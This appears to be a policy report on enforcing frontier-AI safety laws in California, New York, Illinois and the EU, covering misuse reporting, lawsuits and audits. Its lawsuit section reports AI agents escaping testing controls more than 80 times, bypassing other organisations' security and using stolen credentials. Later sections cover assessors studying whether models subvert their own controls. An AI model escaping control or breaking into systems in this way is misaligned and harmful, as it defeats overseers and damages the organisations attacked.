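| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
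| Private right to sue for a missed incident report | None | None | None |

California's penalty clause covers failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send required documents, failing to follow the company's own framework, and making false statements about catastrophic risk. Like New York's main penalty clause, it applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier start-up with $40 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

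The hospitals couldn't use these laws to sue the developer for failing to report. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 gave up liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Victims can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence, as the families from Tumbler Ridge have done. They would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries, which is different from proving that it sent a report late.

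A single maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the biggest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For a company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, the same fine is 0.8% of an average quarter's revenue.

Even repeated violations wouldn't cost much if each missed report counted as one violation. A developer that failed to report three incidents in all three states would face at most $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two. The total of $17 million is 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

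The European maximum is much higher. A company with four quarters like Anthropic's would have a yearly turnover of $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. A fine of that size would outweigh the $2.4 million a year that the developer in the earlier invented example saved by not looking for misuse, as long as the chance of receiving it was more than about one in 850. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, but the Commission can make neglect much more expensive.

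Total penalties under state law could be higher if courts counted each lapse as a separate violation. SB 53 doesn't define a single violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to review every flagged account within 48 hours and misses the deadline for 500 accounts. A court could treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 500 failures, with a maximum of $500 million. It might hesitate to multiply the penalty if one staffing problem caused all the delays, especially since the act ties the amount to severity. Still, the uncertainty gives companies another reason to avoid precise promises.

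### The first public accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that, at this level, the framework also required safeguards to prevent the model from acting deceptively or against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which violates SB 53 even if nobody is harmed.

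OpenAI denied this. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently over long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown this second ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general didn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no lawsuit over the release is publicly known.

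The dispute is about what OpenAI had promised, because the basic facts came from its own framework and the document it published alongside the model, which anyone could compare. An outside group couldn't make a similar accusation about neglected misuse reports, because customers' conversations and the company's internal reviews aren't public. OpenAI's defence also shows that ambiguous wording can protect even the developer that wrote it.

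### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's larger case began with the Hugging Face hack. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), several state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also quoted press reports of disconnected monitoring systems in some earlier tests and of employees who sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

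California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers are responsible for ensuring that their models don't "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", whether in testing or in service. The word "enable" is broad enough to cover misuse by customers.

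Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco on 16 November. He accuses them of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading customers and the public about it.

#### The legal grounds

Bonta bases his claims on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or many people share, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A typical nuisance case might involve a factory that pollutes a river. In this case, Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

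The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* isn't based on SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the case on the forum LessWrong, lists the alleged violations, none of them under SB 53. The fraud allegations include misleading statements by OpenAI and the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials to enter other organisations' systems.

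The choice is surprising because some of the facts seem to suit SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and misled the public about safety. But SB 53 covers an internal policy only if it is part of the company's published framework, and the act's ban on false statements is narrower than a general duty not to mislead the public. Cal OES had already said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, so a claim over a missing report would have been at a disadvantage from the start.

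The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties. In this suit, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, fix the nuisance, return money it gained improperly and give up any related profits. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer as a violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a similar one on advertising, for a large number of misleading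 marketing communications.

#### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, the public did not know about at least 54 of them until the state investigated.

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these problems, because no deaths or injuries are known. The gap between the two figures is more relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. A company can deceive people by suggesting that it has disclosed its problems when it has disclosed only a third of them, even if no law required it to disclose any.

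The figures are hard to compare because different counting rules can produce different totals. Duball reports that by 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of "misaligned activity". It sent notices where a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have disrupted an online service or had some other negative effect. A single escape can affect several organisations, or may affect none outside OpenAI. The court will need a description of each incident, which Bonta says the company refuses to provide.

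Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

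Pusateri pointed to steps OpenAI has taken since July, according to J News Network's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026). The company published its own technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and wrote a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. This addresses part of the accusation about transparency, but not why more than half of the incidents were still undisclosed. OpenAI hadn't filed a response in court when the suit was announced, and no judge has assessed the allegations.

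#### Whether this approach could work for misuse

The suit concerns models in testing, which Bonta says are less protected than OpenAI's released models. But the Unfair Competition Law doesn't distinguish between the two. If a developer advertised that it watches for criminal use around the clock, but nobody read its alerts at weekends, the attorney general could call the advertisement deceptive. He wouldn't need to prove that there were 50 casualties or that an attack had no human supervision.

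Other states are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, with claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. Florida's case is closer to misuse after release than California's case is.

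Eight more states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). None of the eight has a law like SB 53. Vinyas notes that most of the other states mainly accuse OpenAI of hiding the escaped agents from ChatGPT users, whereas Bonta also treats the attacked organisations and the general public as victims. Some of the states are asking for compulsory incident disclosure, so a court could impose a reporting duty on OpenAI alone in a state whose legislature has never passed one.

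Private groups can also use California's Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). California courts have often let plaintiffs base such a claim on a violation of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue, unless the legislature ruled this out. Someone might therefore try to enforce SB 53 through this law. A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general, and the outcome is hard to predict.

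These laws are a weak substitute for a reporting duty because they don't specify in advance how much a company must monitor or whom it must notify. A court can decide whether the company behaved unfairly, but often only years later. The laws are also most useful after a public scandal, when an attorney general already knows something went wrong.

### Why unreported misuse is hard to prove

Suppose a man releases a nerve agent in Chicago in March 2027 and seriously injures 60 people. A week later, an investigator at a frontier developer finds his conversations with its model, but the company reports nothing. In September, the police tell the Illinois attorney general that the man's laptop contains traces of the conversations. To win a case over the failure to report, the attorney general would have to prove at least four things.

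| What the attorney general must prove | Where the evidence is likely to be |
|---|---|
| The man used this developer's frontier model | His laptop and the developer's logs |
| The model gave him expert-level help | The conversations |
| More than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries | Hospital and police records |
| The developer learned enough facts for a reasonable belief and then missed the deadline | Staff messages and internal review records |

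Only the third is easy to prove from outside the company. The fourth is usually the hardest, because it concerns what employees knew and when. If the company has deleted the conversations under its normal retention policy, the only remaining record may be a note that someone opened a file. Lawyers directing the internal investigation may also claim its findings are confidential legal advice.

Automated monitoring makes it harder to prove what a developer knew. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. If a developer also relies on software to monitor its customers, the attorney general may find only alerts that no employee read.

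The attorney general can subpoena records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but someone has to suspect the right company first. That can be difficult because a hospital hit by ransomware usually sees only the malware, which may look the same whether or not a model wrote it. Even after a company has admitted an attack, an investigator may get little information at first, as the dispute with OpenAI shows.

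OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control in the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. This late discovery would help the company under a rule triggered by knowledge, but it can hurt the company under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta cites it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring.

A broken promise to monitor is easier to prove than a missing report. Suppose the developer in the nerve agent case had promised in its framework that staff would review every alert about chemical weapons within a day. The attorney general would need only the times of the alert and the review to show that the developer broke this promise. From 2028, breaking it would be a violation in Illinois regardless of how many people were injured. In Europe, the AI Office could build a similar case from a signatory's monitoring records, even without an incident.

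### Federal efforts to override the state laws

State enforcement also depends on whether federal law preempts the state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can preempt all state regulation of a subject.

In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump tried to limit these laws by executive order. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

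An executive order can't repeal SB 53, so the task force would have to convince a court that an existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the act. It could argue that California is burdening interstate commerce by regulating companies that serve the whole country. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Withholding funds might be more effective, since it could persuade a legislature to weaken a law that would have survived in court.

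Congress could settle the matter, but the effect on misuse reporting would depend on what it passed. If it blocked the state laws without replacing them, state law would no longer require developers to report critical safety incidents to the states or follow their own frameworks. If it replaced them with a duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which covers more incidents that cause no harm, the government might learn more than it does now. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support is pending in Congress.

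The wording of a federal law would also determine whether suits like Bonta's could continue. A law that blocked only state rules written for AI models would probably leave unfair competition and nuisance law in force, because those apply to every business. One that blocked any state action over the safety of AI models might end the suits too. States would then lose both their reporting rules and the laws they have actually used against a frontier developer.

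If federal law preempted the state laws, an American developer with a systemic-risk model on the EU market would still have to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office under EU law. The developer would probably use much of the same monitoring for its American customers, but officials in California, New York and Illinois would have no right to the results.

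## How outsiders can check whether a developer is monitoring

Attorneys general usually investigate only after something has gone wrong. Auditors, outside researchers and employees might notice earlier that a developer has stopped monitoring for misuse, if they have access to the relevant evidence.

Outsiders would need to find out whether the monitoring runs at all, whether it covers the ways people use the model (including through programming interfaces and cloud companies), and whether it catches the misuse it should. They would also need to find out whether the company reports the incidents it finds.

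A developer can do well on one question and fail another. In the hospital attack, the developer's classifiers might run continuously on its own chatbot while the gang worked through another firm's product. They might cover every product but miss the gang because it split its requests into harmless-looking pieces. Or they might flag the gang, but a manager might wrongly decide that nobody has to tell the authorities. The developer's system records can show that the classifiers were running, but they can't easily show which attacks were missed, because a missed attack leaves no alert.

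| Check | Monitoring runs | Covers the relevant uses | Catches misuse | Company reports incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes, if the framework promises monitoring | Only the uses the framework mentions | Only if the auditor tests it | Unclear |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | No | No | Very little | No |
| Alert from the EU's scientific panel | Can prompt the AI Office to ask | The same | The same | The same |
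| METR's staff at Anthropic | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Not for customers' use | No | No | No |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### What the Illinois audit covers

As Latham & Watkins point out, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

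The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as covering only the framework requirements, which is closer to the text.

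One clause supports the wider reading, that the Illinois audit covers incident reporting. A federal rule can replace the Illinois act only if it requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least substantially equivalent to those in the act. That condition makes little sense if the Illinois audit doesn't cover reporting. Even so, an auditor who limited the audit to Section 10 could cite the plain words of the audit clause.

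Section 10 covers monitoring indirectly by requiring the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor has to check whether staff review alerts as quickly as the developer promised, but has almost nothing to measure if the developer promised reviews only "as appropriate".

#### Testing or paperwork

An auditor could confirm that the developer has a monitoring policy, a team and a schedule of meetings without learning whether the team catches anyone misusing the model. The act leaves room for a more thorough audit, because the auditor's report must include "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, and the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where an auditor who relies on a control normally tests whether it works, for example by following a sample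 of payments through the approval process. The same approach to monitoring would mean following a sample of alerts from the classifier to the final decision.

But nobody has written a comparable standard for misuse monitoring, so two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed best practice. Cotra (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. Her main concern is loss of control, where researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Misuse monitoring is easier to audit, because a developer could state what share of known ransomware requests it catches and an auditor could check the figure.

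#### Independence, access and publication

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. It also doesn't define "financial interest", which leaves some doubt about whether a firm that sells the developer other services may audit it.

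The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. It can require them to work on its premises and stop them from copying or removing anything. Such limits are sensible for conversations that contain weapons instructions or medical details.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. A developer could fairly argue that criminals would use its detection rates to find the misuse it is least likely to catch, so the public version might omit the most useful figure in the report. The state can ask for access to the report,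 but that clause also allows redactions.

#### The start in 2028

The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that auditors will have roughly a year and a half from the act's passage to build expertise. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published results could come much later in 2028 or in 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would also show auditors which records developers keep, and a company that deletes its alerts after 30 days would have time to start keeping them longer.

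### Outside evaluators and expert alerts in Europe

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes access to hidden chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

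The Code also protects good-faith research by barring signatories from suing evaluators or cutting off their access in retaliation for running tests or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

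This access lets evaluators find a jailbreak that works, but it doesn't let them see whether anyone at the company noticed them using it. They could learn a little from the company's reaction. If an evaluator made 50 blatant requests for ransomware from an ordinary-looking account and received no warning or ban in two weeks, the monitoring would look weak. But the company might have recognised the evaluator, or might be quietly watching the account. The Code also might not protect a researcher who tried this without applying for evaluator access.

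Industry objected to wide access for evaluators while experts were still drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* opposed a requirement to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with enough time, engineering support and computing budget. It argued that the requirement went far beyond current practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict security rules. It said the Code should recognise alternatives such as outside research and bug bounties.

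The security concern is reasonable because malicious users could do serious damage with a model that has no safeguards. The final Code partly addresses this by letting signatories apply stricter selection and security to that version. The proposed alternatives would do even less to check monitoring. A bug bounty, for example, usually rewards people for finding flaws in a product, which would not include a backlog of unread alerts.

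Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can also ask the Commission to request it.

Suppose four security firms each trace attacks on European companies to the same model, and the panel learns of all four findings. Each firm's evidence is weak on its own, but together the findings could justify an alert, and the AI Office could then use its own powers to ask what the provider had noticed. The panel couldn't easily send an alert about poor monitoring alone, because an alert must be based on a risk from the model.

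### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside assessors into their offices, though no law required it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it can't publish all of its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can study that evidence and publish their conclusions.

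Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This is an improvement on earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to stop publication but didn't use it, and it made no redactions.

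Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions mattered. Readers of a similar report on misuse monitoring might learn that METR thought the monitoring adequate but not see the figures behind that judgment.

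METR's staff may be able to examine how Anthropic monitors its customers, but the published work described here concerns AI research and misaligned models. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a separate study in which outside researchers, including teams from Oxford and METR, posed their own questions for analysis using records of real use, on topics such as users' emotions and the time that coding models save. Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses itself and reviewed every output before releasing it.

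The same method could help with misuse, since it lets outsiders learn from conversations without reading them. But the company being checked would run the analysis itself, which makes the method weaker as a check on monitoring. An auditor would at least want to verify that the company had included all the relevant conversations.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four study how OpenAI's models behave.

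- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for unusual behaviour that internal tests and monitoring may have missed, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news site.
- Goodfire will analyse signals inside models during training, the same report adds.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives their task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
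- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what Transluce's staff can see: several models, selected internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts of training and evaluation runs. The list doesn't include customers' conversations, so Transluce may not be able to tell whether OpenAI would notice customers misusing its models.

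Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, so it avoids one of the pressures that an Illinois auditor faces.

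Critics have focused on the level of access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. For misuse, what assessors examine matters more than how much access they have, because an assessor with an employee's access to every training run would still learn nothing about what customers do.

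### What employees can disclose

Employees are most likely to know if nobody reads the alerts at weekends or if a manager decided not to file a report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger.

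An investigator who reviews alerts about nerve agents would almost certainly qualify for whistleblower protection. An investigator who works only on romance scams might not, nor might an engineer who happens to see that the company has switched off a classifier. Contractors who read flagged conversations probably don't qualify, because the definition refers to employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Narrow eligibility matters particularly for monitoring because the person who notices a failure may be a data engineer or an outside reviewer rather than a member of the safety team. California employees who don't qualify can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation.

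Whether an employee can safely disclose a problem also depends on what the company promised. Suppose a covered employee learns that a backlog of cyber alerts has gone unread for three weeks. If the company's framework promises a review within 48 hours, the backlog is a violation, and the employee can report it under SB 53. Without that promise, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the backlog created a danger from a catastrophic risk. That may be difficult, because the unread alerts may concern ordinary hacking that falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

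Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee but also protects other employees. Its act amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The new clause doesn't specify a recipient, while most of the older clauses list government bodies, courts or supervisors. Read literally, it might protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, although a court could decide otherwise. Covered employees can also report to the emergency management agency or use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

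Davis Wright Tremaine lists another Illinois addition, an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who reported. California's SB 53 already requires nearly the same channel from large developers, so this changes little. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on general employment law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act.

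An employee can reveal that the company stopped monitoring or didn't send a report. But even a well-informed employee may not know how much misuse the monitoring misses, because the company may never have measured it.

### Measuring detection with planted cases

An auditor would struggle to measure how much serious misuse the software missed by reading a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, because such misuse is so rare that even a large sample would probably contain none.

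Planting test cases is more efficient. The auditor writes conversations modelled on known misuse, sends them through accounts that look like ordinary customers', and counts how many the company catches. Only a few senior people at the company should know about the test. The requests should concern computers that the auditor controls, and none should be able to produce usable weapons instructions.

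The auditor also has to define "caught" in advance. Suppose it means that a person at the company confirms the account as a case of serious misuse within 48 hours. The auditor plants 200 cases, 120 with the whole request in one conversation and 80 with the request split across several, as the hospital gang did. The results below are invented.

| Planted cases | Number | Flagged by software | Confirmed by a person in time | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
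|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in one conversation | 120 | 110 | 100 | 83% | 77–90% |
| Request split across conversations | 80 | 30 | 20 | 25% | 16–34% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% |

The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If *p* is the detection rate in the test and *n* the number of planted cases, a simple formula for the interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

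For all 200 cases, this gives 0.60 ± 0.068, or 53% to 67%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so the auditor shouldn't plant the same request 200 times with a few words changed.

The software flagged 70% of the cases, and the company could truthfully advertise that figure. But the company still missed 80 cases. The software flagged 20 of these, but reviewers didn't confirm them in time, perhaps because there were too few reviewers. The software never flagged the other 60, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't help with those.

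The overall rate of 60% also depends on the auditor's mix of cases. If three-quarters of real attackers split their requests, the company would catch only about 40% of all attackers (a quarter of 83% plus three-quarters of 25%). An auditor should therefore publish a rate for each type of case. It should also publish one for each way of reaching the model, because a developer that catches misuse on its own chatbot may miss it when people use the model through a cloud reseller.

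Even if the company catches all 60 planted cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 planted cases.

A company could catch all misuse by flagging every customer, so the auditor should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, such as students' questions about malware. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10 of 200 harmless cases as misuse, the false alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%.

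The test only measures how well the company detects types of misuse the auditor already knows about, so the detection rate for new methods is probably lower. Staff who suspect a test may also work harder than usual. A planted case hurts nobody, so it can't show whether the company reports real incidents.

To test reporting, the auditor could give the incident team 20 invented case files, ten of which meet a legal definition, and see which ones the team would report and how fast. The result would be only a rough guide with so few files, because a team that correctly reports nine of the ten might have a true rate as low as about 55%. The auditor could also compare the company's real incident files with the reports it sent to the authorities to see whether it left any out.

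An Illinois auditor might not be able to insist on planting test cases. The act gives auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention test traffic, so a developer might refuse. The auditor could reply that testing is a best practice, but that argument will be weak until several developers have accepted such tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and a published method for these tests would help. Even with a method, an auditor who found that a developer detected 60% of the planted cases couldn't call that a violation unless the developer had promised more in its framework.
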